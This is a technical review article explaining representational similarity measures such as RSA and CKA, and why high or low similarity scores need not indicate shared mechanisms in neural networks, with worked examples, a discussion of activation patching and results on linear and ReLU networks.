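# Representational similarity and shared mechanism in neural networks that compute the same function

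## What similarity scores measure and what it means to share a mechanism

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer contains many units, called neurons, and a neuron's activation is the number it produces for a given input. The strengths of the connections between neurons, called weights, start at random values and change during training. Two networks that learn the same task almost never end up with the same weights, so comparing them weight by weight reveals little. Researchers often compare activations instead. They run the same inputs through both networks, record the activations of one layer in each, and calculate a score for how similar the two sets are. Neuroscientists use the same scores to compare brain regions, or a brain with a network.

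Two networks can be alike in function, representation, or mechanism. They compute the same function if they give the same output for every input. They have similar representations if the activations of a chosen layer, over a chosen set of inputs, resemble each other by some measure. They share a mechanism if they turn inputs into outputs by the same steps, with the same internal quantities causing the output. Researchers often take a high similarity score as a sign that two networks work in the same way, which conflates these three properties.

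Suppose two clerks check lists of names for duplicates. One sorts each list alphabetically and looks for identical neighbours. The other reads the list in its original order, ticks each name off on a roll, and reports a duplicate on reaching a name that already has a tick. The clerks agree on every list, so they compute the same function, but they use different mechanisms. Their paperwork corresponds to a network's representations, and comparing it can mislead. If both clerks start by copying out the whole list, most of their paperwork will match, even though the copy has no bearing on how either finds a duplicate. An onlooker would learn more by secretly adding a tick to the roll beside a name the second clerk has yet to reach. That clerk would then report a duplicate that does not exist, while the sorting clerk's answer would stay the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations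 Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) studies the closely related task of deciding whether a sequence of *n* numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to *n* exactly once, which a network can do by sorting or by counting.

The three questions are partly linked. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. Networks with matching outputs, however, may have dissimilar representations. Agreement on a test set also does not establish that two networks compute the same function, because the test inputs may have been easy and unusual inputs may reveal differences. For simple linear networks, *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows analytically that networks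 can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with the same representations.

### Four scores and what each one ignores

In the formulas below, the matrices *X* and *Y* hold the activations of two layers for the same *n* inputs. Each row corresponds to one input and each column to one neuron, and every column has a mean of zero.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It starts with a table for each system, the representational dissimilarity matrix or RDM, which lists how far apart the activations are for every pair of inputs. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe this table as a record of which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasises and which it plays down. RSA then correlates the two tables:

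$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\big(v(D_X),\,v(D_Y)\big)$$

Here $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the RDMs, and $v$ lists the entries below the diagonal, so that each pair of inputs counts once. The review *Representational geometry* explains that the method is attractive because it doesn't require researchers to match neurons in one system to neurons in the other. The two RDMs have the same rows and columns, one for each input, regardless of how many neurons each system has. RSA is a family of scores, since a researcher can choose both the distance and the type of correlation.

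Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares tables of pairs, but it uses inner products, which are large when two activation vectors are long and point the same way. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare networks. Its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

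where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives a geometric reading: CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two inner-product tables, treated as two long vectors. It runs from 0 to 1.

Linear predictivity asks how well a linear regression on one layer reproduces the other. Its usual form is the share of variance that the best fit explains:

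$$R^2(Y\to X)=1-\frac{\min_{B}\lVert X-YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

The direction matters. A layer that holds ten quantities can predict a layer that holds two of them perfectly, while the reverse prediction fails.

The Procrustes score looks for the orthogonal matrix *Q* (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that brings one set of activations as close as possible to the other:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F=\sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*}$$

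The last norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The full expression is a distance, so zero means a perfect match. Many researchers first divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm and then use $\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*/(\lVert X\rVert_F\lVert Y\rVert_F)$ as a similarity between 0 and 1.

Every one of these scores treats some differences between layers as no difference at all:

| Score | Rotation of the activations | Scaling all activations by one factor | Any invertible linear map |
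|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distances | ignores | ignores | does not ignore |
| RSA with correlation distances | does not ignore | ignores | does not ignore |
| Linear CKA | ignores | ignores | does not ignore |
| Linear predictivity | ignores | ignores | ignores for the predicting layer only |
| Procrustes | ignores | ignores after normalisation | does not ignore |

An invertible linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others without losing information. Researchers disagree about whether a similarity score should ignore such maps. The argument for ignoring them is that if the next layer multiplies the activations *X* by weights *W*, then replacing *X* with *XA* and *W* with *A*⁻¹*W*, where *A* is an invertible matrix, leaves the product and everything computed from it unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues grant that this change does not seem to alter how the network operates,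 but they argue that a score should not ignore it because scale carries information. Gradient descent, the usual training method, is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and networks that start from different random weights tend to develop the same large directions. They also prove that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a score that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same value for every layer of full rank, so it cannot distinguish between them.

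Their objection concerns what training does and what a score can estimate. It doesn't affect the algebraic point that matters for mechanism, which is that a compensated stretch changes the geometry without changing any later step. The same caution applies to the main test supporting CKA. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of identical design from different random weights, then used each score to find, for every layer of one network, the most similar layer of another. CKA picked the layer at the same depth 99.3 per cent of the time and linear regression 45.4 per cent. This is good evidence that CKA finds corresponding layers, but the test assumes that the layer at the same depth is the right match and does not examine what either layer does. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) also notes that RSA, CKA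 and linear predictivity can disagree about the same pair of systems.

### A worked example

The smallest version of the duplicate check takes a list of two items, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if they differ. Two small networks can compute this, each with two hidden neurons. The neurons use the ReLU nonlinearity, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

The comparing network subtracts the items. Its neurons hold ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), and it adds them to get the output. The counting network adds the items up. Its neurons hold ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), and its output is the first minus twice the second. The four possible inputs give these activations:

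| Input | Comparing network | Counting network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The RDMs follow directly. With squared Euclidean distance, the six pairs of inputs come out as:

| Pair of inputs | Comparing network | Counting network |
|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 1 | 1 |
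| 00 and 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 11 | 0 | 5 |
| 01 and 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 01 and 11 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 2 |

For RSA, subtracting each column's mean (1 and 11/6), multiplying the columns entry by entry and adding the products gives −5. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, √(2 × 14.83) ≈ 5.45, gives a correlation of −0.92, and the pair closest together in one network is the furthest apart in the other.

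CKA first subtracts the column means from the activations themselves. The matrix $Y^{\top}X$ then has two zeros and two entries of −0.25, so its squared entries sum to 0.125. The norms in the denominator are 1.118 and 2.562, so CKA is 0.125 / 2.864 ≈ 0.04. The normalised Procrustes similarity is 0.17. Linear regression from the counting layer explains 33 per cent of the variance in the comparing layer, and regression in the other direction explains 9 per cent.

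The scores are low because the hidden layers share only one of the two directions in which each varies. The shared direction encodes the answer, whether the items differ, and the layers share it because both networks read their output from it. The other direction encodes which item is larger in the comparing network and the total in the counting network. Those two quantities are uncorrelated over the four inputs, so they add nothing to the match. Here low scores and different mechanisms occur together, as the usual reading of the scores would suggest.

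### The level at which a mechanism is described

Whether the two small networks have different mechanisms depends on how detailed the description is. Both apply two ReLU neurons to the items and combine the results linearly, so at that level of description they work the same way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the general point with stochastic gradient descent, which programmers can carry out in many ways. Adam fixes one schedule of updates, and a particular run of Adam also fixes the learning rate. The same computation can be correctly described as stochastic gradient descent, as Adam, or as Adam with that learning rate.

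Sun and Toneva describe two extremes in how finely a neural network can be divided into variables. If a single variable represents the whole network, any two networks that compute the same function are trivially alike. If every neuron is a separate variable, hardly any two separately trained networks match. Useful comparisons lie between these extremes, at the level of the circuit (the subset of components that carries out a given behaviour) or the algorithm (the steps, described in terms of variables without reference to particular weights).

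Whether two networks share a mechanism can depend on the level of description. Multiplying the activation of the comparing network's first neuron by ten and dividing its output weight by ten changes the weights but not the circuit or the algorithm. Two clerks who sort names in opposite alphabetical orders follow the same algorithm if it is described as "sort, then check neighbours", but different algorithms if the description includes the order. Sun and Toneva also draw on a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that several circuits can realise one algorithm and several algorithms can fit one circuit. They conclude that comparing one circuit with one interpretation is ill-defined, and propose instead to call two interpretations equivalent when every network that implements one also implements the other.

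Any claim that two networks share a mechanism therefore depends on the level of detail chosen. People may agree on every measurement and disagree about the claim only because they chose different levels.

### Testing an algorithm by intervention

An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records part of its activations, then runs it on the base, overwrites that same part with the recorded values, lets the computation continue, and observes the output.

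To test a proposed algorithm this way, the experimenter first chooses an alignment, which specifies which part of the network stands for which of the algorithm's variables. The experimenter then makes matching swaps in the algorithm and the network and checks whether the outputs agree. The proportion of swaps on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. If it is 100 per cent, then under that alignment the algorithm correctly predicts how the network responds to both normal inputs and swaps.

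*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a tiny network that computes the logical AND of two inputs. The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then checks that both are true. The network's two hidden neurons hold the input pair rotated by 20 degrees, and the output is positive when the neurons' sum exceeds 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source, copying the first variable from source to base changes the algorithm's values from (false, true) to (true, true), so its answer becomes true. Copying the first neuron in the network gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below the threshold, so the network's answer stays false. The algorithm therefore fails to describe the network when each variable is matched to a single neuron. The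 two agree in every case if the hidden layer is rotated back by 20 degrees before the first coordinate is swapped and then rotated forward again, because the network stores each input along a direction that combines both neurons.

Finding such directions by hand is impractical in a larger network, so Geiger and colleagues propose distributed alignment search, which learns the rotation. With the network's weights frozen, it uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the layer under which swapping chosen coordinates has the effects that the algorithm predicts. They tested it on a network that takes four objects and classifies whether the two pairs have the same relation, where each pair's objects are either the same or different. The natural algorithm computes the relation within each pair and then compares the two results. In the first layer, the search found an alignment with this algorithm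 that was 100 per cent accurate, while the best alignment from an exhaustive search over groups of neurons reached 60 per cent. Alignments with an alternative algorithm, whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object, were between 46 and 55 per cent accurate, which is about chance.

Even a perfect alignment can leave doubt about what the variable is. In a second experiment, with the language model BERT, the method found a perfect alignment for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A further search split that part of the network into one piece for each word, with an accuracy of up to 98 per cent. The model was storing the two words and had not yet computed the relation from them. The same split failed for the objects in the first experiment, which suggests that the network there does compute sameness itself.

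The search for an alignment also needs limits. When Geiger and colleagues applied their method to untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance, accuracy did not improve in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues discuss a stronger result by Sutter and others, that under minimal conditions every network implements every algorithm if the alignment may be any invertible transformation, however complex. A successful intervention is therefore stronger evidence when the alignment is simple, such as a rotation, and holds on inputs not used in the search. Some researchers also test for a shared mechanism directly by moving activations from one network into another.

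### The inference in both directions

Researchers draw two inferences about mechanism from the geometry of networks' layers. They infer from a high similarity score that two networks share a mechanism, and from a low score that the mechanisms differ. These inferences are logically separate, so evidence against one does not refute the other. Small changes to the comparing and counting networks show how each can fail.

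Suppose we add two hidden neurons to each network that hold three times the value of each input, and set their output weights to zero. Each network still computes its answer as before, one by subtraction and the other by counting. But the copied inputs now dominate the distances between activations, so CKA rises from 0.04 to 0.98 and RSA from −0.92 to 0.90. An interchange intervention on the added neurons has no effect on any output, because their output weights are zero. The scores reflect information that is present in a layer, whether or not the network uses it.

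Two networks can also share a mechanism and still get a low similarity score. Suppose we add to one of two identical comparing networks an idle neuron that holds three times the sum of the inputs, again with an output weight of zero. The working parts of the two networks still have identical weights, yet CKA falls from 1 to 0.06 and RSA from 1 to −0.92. The scores can drop even without an idle neuron. Multiplying one working neuron by ten and dividing its output weight by ten lowers CKA to 0.75 and RSA to 0.59, while linear regression still predicts each layer perfectly from the other. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the general point that unequally scaled, duplicated and redundant features all affect raw RSA and CKA, so even exact alignment between two networks need not produce a high score.

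These examples were constructed by hand, and training might rarely produce large structures that the network doesn't use, or stretch one direction far more in one network than in another. If so, similar geometry could still be correlated with shared mechanism in trained networks, though this isn't guaranteed. Testing this requires comparing networks whose mechanisms are known from evidence other than the similarity scores.

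## Linear networks that compute one function with many representations

Linear networks are the easiest case to start with because mathematicians can work out all of their solutions on paper. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix to get a hidden layer, then multiplies the hidden layer by a second matrix to get the output. It has no nonlinearity, so the whole network is equivalent to the product of the two matrices. Many pairs of matrices have the same product. Braun and colleagues derive all the pairs that solve a given task and examine how much the hidden layer can vary among them.

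### A change that the next layer undoes

Let the input be a column vector $x$, the hidden layer $h=W_1x$ and the output $W_2h$. A compensated linear map, like those considered earlier, replaces $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix of the right size:

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)\,x = W_2W_1\,x$$

The output stays the same, but the hidden activations change from $h$ to $Qh$, and their geometry usually changes. The representational similarity matrix (RSM) contains the inner product of the hidden activations for every pair of inputs. If the columns of $H$ hold those activations, the RSM changes from $H^{\top}H$ to $H^{\top}Q^{\top}QH$. If $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, the RSM does not change, because $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity matrix.

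Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. The hidden layer copies the input, and the outputs are the sum and the difference of the two numbers:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad Q=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad Q^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The transformed network has first-layer weights $QW_1=Q$ and readout weights

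$$W_2Q^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

Three inputs give these activations:

| Input | Hidden layer, original | Hidden layer, transformed | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| B = (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| C = (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |

For input A, the second output of the transformed network is 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 1, as in the original. The geometry of the hidden layers is quite different. In the original layer, A and C are the closest pair, with a squared distance of 1, against 2 for A and B and 5 for B and C. In the transformed layer, A and C are the furthest apart, with a squared distance of 2, against 1 for each of the other pairs. RSA on these squared distances is −0.69, and CKA is 0.46. Linear regression predicts each layer perfectly from the other, because an invertible matrix connects them.

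Described neuron by neuron, the two networks have different mechanisms, since the transformed network computes the difference of the inputs by subtracting three times one neuron's activation from twice the other's. But adding a vector $v$ to the original hidden layer changes the output exactly as adding $Qv$ to the transformed one does, so every intervention on one hidden layer has an exact counterpart in the other. If we treat the hidden layer as a vector space and ignore which neuron holds which quantity, the networks share a mechanism, and the low scores reflect only a choice of coordinates.

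### One hidden layer, two functions

Networks can also have identical representations but compute different functions. Suppose a second network keeps the original hidden layer, but its readout copies the first hidden neuron to both outputs and ignores the other neuron. The two networks have identical hidden activations, so their RSMs match exactly and every similarity score is perfect. But the copying network outputs (1, 1) for both A and C, while the original network gives them different outputs. The networks also respond differently to interventions. On input A, the second hidden neuron is 0. Overwriting it with its value on input B, which is 1, changes the original network's output from (1, 1) to (2, 0) but doesn't change the copying network's output.

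Refining the score would not help here, because the difference lies entirely in weights after the measured layer. In *The Geometry of Updates*, Sweeney (2026) proves a version of this point about how networks learn. When a classifier trains on one example, the gradient for its output layer is the product of the activations entering that layer and the errors at its outputs. Sweeney considers two tasks that share a frozen network and test inputs but use separate sets of labels. The activations are identical, but the errors fall on different outputs, so the gradients of the two tasks are always perpendicular. A score calculated from activations alone, such as CKA, gives this pair the same value as a task compared with itself, so no formula can convert CKA into a measure of how similarly two tasks would update the output layer.

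Sweeney also tested this on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, using classification tasks whose prompts had the same fixed beginning and differed only in the word used as the label. Activation-based scores identified the task on which prior training would help most 20 per cent of the time, which is chance, while a measure that included the errors did so 66.7 per cent of the time. Across 100 more natural subject domains, activation scores were competitive. The theorem concerns only future updates to one layer. It does not address how a trained network computes its answers, for which the copying network is the corresponding example.

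*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity implies functional similarity, which seems to rule out the copying network. The paper calls two layers functionally similar for a task if neither adds any information about the right answer once the other is known, meaning that the conditional mutual information is zero in both directions. Representational similarity is the same condition with the network's input in place of the right answer. The first implies the second because if neither layer adds anything about the input, neither can add anything about an answer that follows from the input.

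The two results do not conflict, because they use "functional" in different senses. Almudévar and Ortega define it by what an ideal reader could extract from a layer, and state that the actual output layers of the two networks need not agree. Someone with access to the shared hidden layer could calculate the sum, the difference or the copy, whichever network the layer came from. The theorem therefore holds for this pair even though the two networks compute different functions. Braun and colleagues use "function" to mean what the network's own readout produces, which the theorem does not cover.

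Almudévar and Ortega also use an unusual definition of representational similarity, which ignores geometry. The original and transformed hidden layers count as perfectly similar, despite an RSA of −0.69, because each determines the other. To account for geometry, they limit the reader to a family of operations, such as rotations or linear maps, and count only the information that this family can use. Two layers may then differ for a reader limited to rotations but be equivalent for one that can apply any linear map. Representational similarity implies functional similarity, but the converse fails because one of two layers that support the same task can retain details of the input that the task does not need. These extra details account for much of the variety among linear networks.

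### Four types of solution

Braun and colleagues divide the input space of any task into directions that are relevant, directions that vary in the data but are irrelevant, and directions that the training data never vary along. For example, a network might learn to predict the postage on a parcel from its weight, the colour of its wrapping and whether it is fragile. Weight affects the price, while colour varies but doesn't affect it. If every parcel in the training data is sturdy, the data contain no evidence about the effect of fragility. Solutions differ in how they treat the second and third groups. The analysis assumes that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output, but it needs no assumptions about the structure of the data or the training method.

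The four types all reach the lowest possible squared error on the training data. They differ in what else they minimise:

| Solution type | Quantity it minimises | Does the training data fix the RSM? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing further | no |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$, the size of the whole map | no |
| Minimum representation-norm | $\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$, hidden activations plus readout weights | yes |
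| Minimum weight-norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$, all the weights | yes |

In this table, $X$ holds the training inputs as columns. A general solution can store the colour of the wrapping in its hidden layer, and its output can respond to fragility in any way. The output of a least-squares solution doesn't respond to fragility, but its hidden layer can still represent both colour and fragility. In a minimum representation-norm solution, the hidden layer doesn't represent colour, because doing so would increase its activation without improving the output. Its input weights for fragility remain free, since no training parcel uses them. In a minimum weight-norm solution, the hidden layer represents neither colour nor fragility.

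Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data fully determine its RSM, and task-agnostic if the RSM depends on which of the equally good weights the network happens to have. The last two types in the table are task-specific. Their hidden layers can still differ from network to network, but only by a rotation or reflection. For a minimum representation-norm solution, the RSM depends on which inputs call for similar outputs. The minimum weight-norm RSM is

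$$\mathrm{RSM}=X^{\top}VSV^{\top}X$$

where $USV^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition of the least-squares map. This mixes similarity among the required outputs with similarity among the inputs themselves. The two types coincide if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable in every direction.

In the earlier example, minimizing the weight norm selects one geometry. The squared weights add up to 6 in the original network and 21 in the transformed one. The smallest possible total for a network that computes the sum and difference is about 5.66. The original network reaches this total if its first-layer weights grow by 19 per cent and its readout weights shrink to compensate. This change multiplies every distance by the same factor, so it does not affect RSA or CKA. The original network therefore has the minimum weight-norm geometry, apart from overall scale, while the transformed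 network's geometry is far from it.

In a larger example, Braun and colleagues used 16 items from a hierarchy of objects and living things. Each item, such as a pea, enters the network as a random vector, and 31 outputs record its place in the hierarchy: alive, a plant, a vegetable and so on. They found a task-agnostic solution in which the 16 hidden activation patterns draw an elephant when plotted. Its RSM has plenty of structure, but none of it reflects the hierarchy. In the two task-specific types of solution, the individual activations look random, but the RSM shows the hierarchy because items that are close in it have similar activations.

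Task-agnostic solutions can differ by more than a change of coordinates. A network may encode the colour of a parcel's wrapping in the same hidden direction as the parcel's weight, so long as it also stores colour elsewhere and the readout subtracts it. Intervening on this second copy of colour changes the predicted postage, but a network that never stored colour has no copy to intervene on. The set of equally good solutions therefore includes pairs that share a mechanism under different geometry and pairs whose mechanisms differ, and an observer can't tell which kind of pair they have found from the shared function alone.

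### Scores along random walks

Simulations by Braun and colleagues show how much similarity scores can change while the function stays the same. They trained networks with six inputs, 16 hidden neurons and two outputs on four random examples. They then moved the weights in small random steps, returning after each step to a solution of the same type. They did this separately for least-squares, minimum representation-norm and minimum weight-norm solutions. Over 100 steps, they compared the hidden layers of networks that computed the same function and of networks that computed different ones.

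RSA scores that involved a least-squares solution fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the functions matched. Scores between task-specific solutions stayed constant, as they must if each solution's RSM is unique. But a minimum representation-norm solution and a minimum weight-norm solution of the same task did not match perfectly, because each type has its own geometry. A researcher who found an RSA score of 0.6 between two such networks would need to know which type of solution each one had before concluding anything about their functions.

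Linear predictivity also depended mostly on the type of solution. Scores were slightly higher on average for networks with the same function, but the choice of predicting layer mattered more. Least-squares layers predicted other layers well even across functions. The reverse, predicting a task-agnostic layer from a task-specific one, gave the lowest scores among networks with the same function. Braun and colleagues explain this by the number of independent directions in each layer. With two outputs, a task-specific layer varies along at most two directions, whereas a task-agnostic layer can use more.

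The small size of the experiment exaggerates this result. Four inputs can produce at most four independent activation patterns, and a layer that has all four can reproduce any target by linear regression, even random numbers. Braun and colleagues scored each regression on the same inputs they used to fit it, so the scores could not detect overfitting. They present the simulations as illustrations and note that the exact outcomes depend on the task and settings. The algebra behind the RSA result does not depend on the number of inputs in this way.

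They also trained a linear decoder to read the correct output from the hidden layer at the start of a walk. The decoder's error rose quickly as the weights moved, but the network's own output never changed because its readout weights moved along with the hidden layer. Neuroscientists have observed a similar drift in animals, whose neural responses to a stimulus change over time while behaviour stays stable. The analysis shows that such drift can occur without any change in function, but it doesn't establish that this happens in brains.

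### What noise selects

Trained networks often do have representations that reflect their task, and something other than the function must explain this. Braun and colleagues first consider whether such representations generalise better, and find that in linear networks they need not. The solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset include task-agnostic ones, so good performance on new data does not constrain the hidden geometry.

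Noise in the inputs doesn't favour task-specific representations either. Random input noise adds an expected error proportional to $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$, which depends only on the network's overall map. Least-squares solutions minimise this added error, and they can be task-agnostic. The original and transformed networks in the two-by-two example compute the same map, so input noise increases their expected error by the same amount.

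Noise in the weights has a different effect. After scaling the noise in each layer to simplify the formula, Braun and colleagues find that the part of the expected error that differs between solutions is proportional to

$$\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$$

The hidden activations multiply any error in the readout weights, and the readout weights multiply any error in the first layer. Only minimum representation-norm solutions, which are task-specific, minimise the sum of these two effects. For the three inputs A, B and C, the sum is 8 in the original network and 22 in the transformed one, and the minimum is about 7.7. The transformed network computes small answers as differences between larger terms, so a slight error in a weight causes a larger error in the output.

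This gives one reason why independently trained networks might arrive at similar geometry without being directly trained to do so. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, has a similar effect, and there is evidence that gradient descent can favour small-norm solutions even without a penalty. When training favours small weights, matching RSMs reflect that shared preference as well as the shared task. Braun and colleagues stress that researchers have to justify this preference case by case.

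### ReLU networks and parameter symmetries

Practical networks are nonlinear, and nobody has a complete description of their solutions. Braun and colleagues therefore tested specific changes to a trained one. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, starting from small weights, and obtained an RSM in which the digit classes stood out. They then used an optimisation method to reshape the hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image, though the network's exact outputs could change. Other changes that left the outputs for the data unchanged also produced a task-agnostic RSM.

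Braun and colleagues tested four such changes under noise, using networks trained from eight random starting points. They scaled up each neuron's input weights and scaled down its output weights, added idle neurons with zero output weight, duplicated neurons while halving their output weights, or altered the input weights along directions that no training image uses. None of these changes affected test error when noise was close to zero. Input noise harmed only the networks with altered input weights. Weight noise harmed the scaled, idle-neuron and duplicated networks more than the originals, though duplication did less damage because errors in the copies partly cancel. These results agree with the linear theory. However, the researchers constructed all the task-agnostic ReLU networks from a network that had learned a task-specific representation, so the experiment shows that such networks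 can exist but not how often training produces them.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, turn these separate tricks into a general account of networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every possible input. The symmetries they consider include rescaling, duplicating neurons, and adding groups of neurons whose contributions to the output cancel. They prove that all of these symmetries act on the hidden layer through some combination of adding, duplicating and scaling features, where a feature is one neuron's activations across the inputs.

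These operations matter for geometry because each neuron contributes its own term to the RSM. If $v_j$ lists the activations of neuron $j$ over all the inputs, then

$$H^{\top}H=\sum_j v_jv_j^{\top}$$

Duplicating or scaling a feature changes the weight of its term, and adding a feature introduces a new term. Theiss and colleagues therefore split the RSM of a ReLU network into an essential part, from features the function requires, and an auxiliary part, from everything else. Every network related by these symmetries must represent each essential feature, possibly with its direction reversed. The auxiliary part can be as large as the available neurons and scaling allow.

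Theiss and colleagues demonstrate this with XOR, the same task that the comparing and counting networks solve. Gradient descent from random starting weights found six distinct solutions, each with two ReLU neurons. The solutions fall into two families, whose functions agree on the four XOR inputs but differ elsewhere. RSMs from different families are nearly uncorrelated. Theiss and colleagues then took a solution from one family and added copies of a feature from the other, scaled up and given zero output weight. This moved the solution's RSM towards that of the other family without changing its function. They also produced networks with the same function and nearly uncorrelated RSMs.

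In ReLU networks, the range of RSA scores that one function can produce against a fixed reference grows with each added hidden neuron until it reaches a limit, which is the same for every function. If the number of inputs compared is at most the input dimension plus one, then, barring coincidences, a wide enough network can produce scores arbitrarily close to both 1 and −1. Adding $P(P-1)/2-1$ neurons to the smallest width that can compute the function is enough, where $P$ is the number of inputs compared. That is 189 extra neurons for 20 inputs and 4,949 for 100. These bounds describe what is possible with suitably chosen weights and do not indicate which scores training produces.

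As in linear networks, choosing the smallest weights can remove the freedom to vary the representation without changing the function. Under conditions that all six XOR solutions satisfy, Theiss and colleagues show that minimising the sum of squared weights eliminates the auxiliary part and weights each essential feature by its contribution to the output. The resulting RSM is the same at every sufficient width. It is unique only for a given function, and two networks can solve the same task with different functions, as the two XOR families do. The results cover only networks with one hidden layer, and Theiss and colleagues do not claim to have found every change that preserves a function.

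### The argument that hard tasks force alignment

*Contravariance Theory*, by Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi, argues, in contrast, that two networks that solve a sufficiently hard task without redundancy must be closely aligned. It builds on an informal principle proposed by Cao and Yamins in 2024, that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Comparisons with the brain motivate the theory. Networks that perform better on visual or auditory tasks also tend to predict neural responses better, early layers tend to match early brain areas, and vision networks reliably develop edge detectors like those in the visual cortex. These regularities would be hard to explain if almost any representation could serve a function.

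The theory defines two degrees of alignment between layers' preactivations, the summed inputs that neurons receive before the nonlinearity. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns the preactivations of one into those of the other without losing information. They are strongly aligned if their individual neurons match, apart from rescaling in ReLU networks. The original and transformed linear networks above are weakly but not strongly aligned.

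The first main theorem shows when that gap closes. A ReLU neuron bends the network's response where its preactivation crosses zero. Suppose one network's neurons receive $z_1$ and $z_2$, and another's receive the mixture given by the matrix $Q$ from before, $2z_1+z_2$ and $z_1+z_2$. In a linear network the readout can undo this mixture, but with ReLUs the second network bends along different lines in the input space, and changing the readout weights cannot move those bends. Two networks that are weakly aligned both before and after the nonlinearity must therefore bend in the same places, so their neurons match and the linear construction does not refute the theory.

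The theorem covers only neurons that the task uses. To count as used, a ReLU neuron must have a preactivation that crosses zero on the task's inputs and at least one nonzero output weight. In this theory, a task's difficulty is $m$, the smallest number of used neurons with which a layer can solve it. In a layer of $d$ neurons, at least a fraction $m/d$ must match. For example, if a layer of 100 neurons must use at least 80 to solve a task, at least 80 per cent of the layer's neurons match.

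A second theorem assumes weak alignment only at the final layer, rather than at every layer. Two networks with identical outputs automatically meet this condition. Strong alignment then spreads backwards through the earlier layers, a process *Contravariance Theory* calls zippering. The theorem also requires every layer to be minimal, meaning that its units compute distinguishable functions and none is redundant. There are exceptions, such as blocks of layers that together compute nothing, but they occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. Training does not sample evenly from that space, so the result relies on training not favoring the exceptions. The paper lists this and minimality as assumptions that future work has to check.

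Real networks agree only approximately, and for them the theory gives a bound. If $e$ is the mismatch at the final layer, and layer $\ell$ can magnify a mismatch by at most $L_\ell$ on the way back, the fraction of neurons in layer $r$ that match with accuracy $\theta$ is at least

$$1-\frac{e^2\prod_{\ell}L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2d_r}$$

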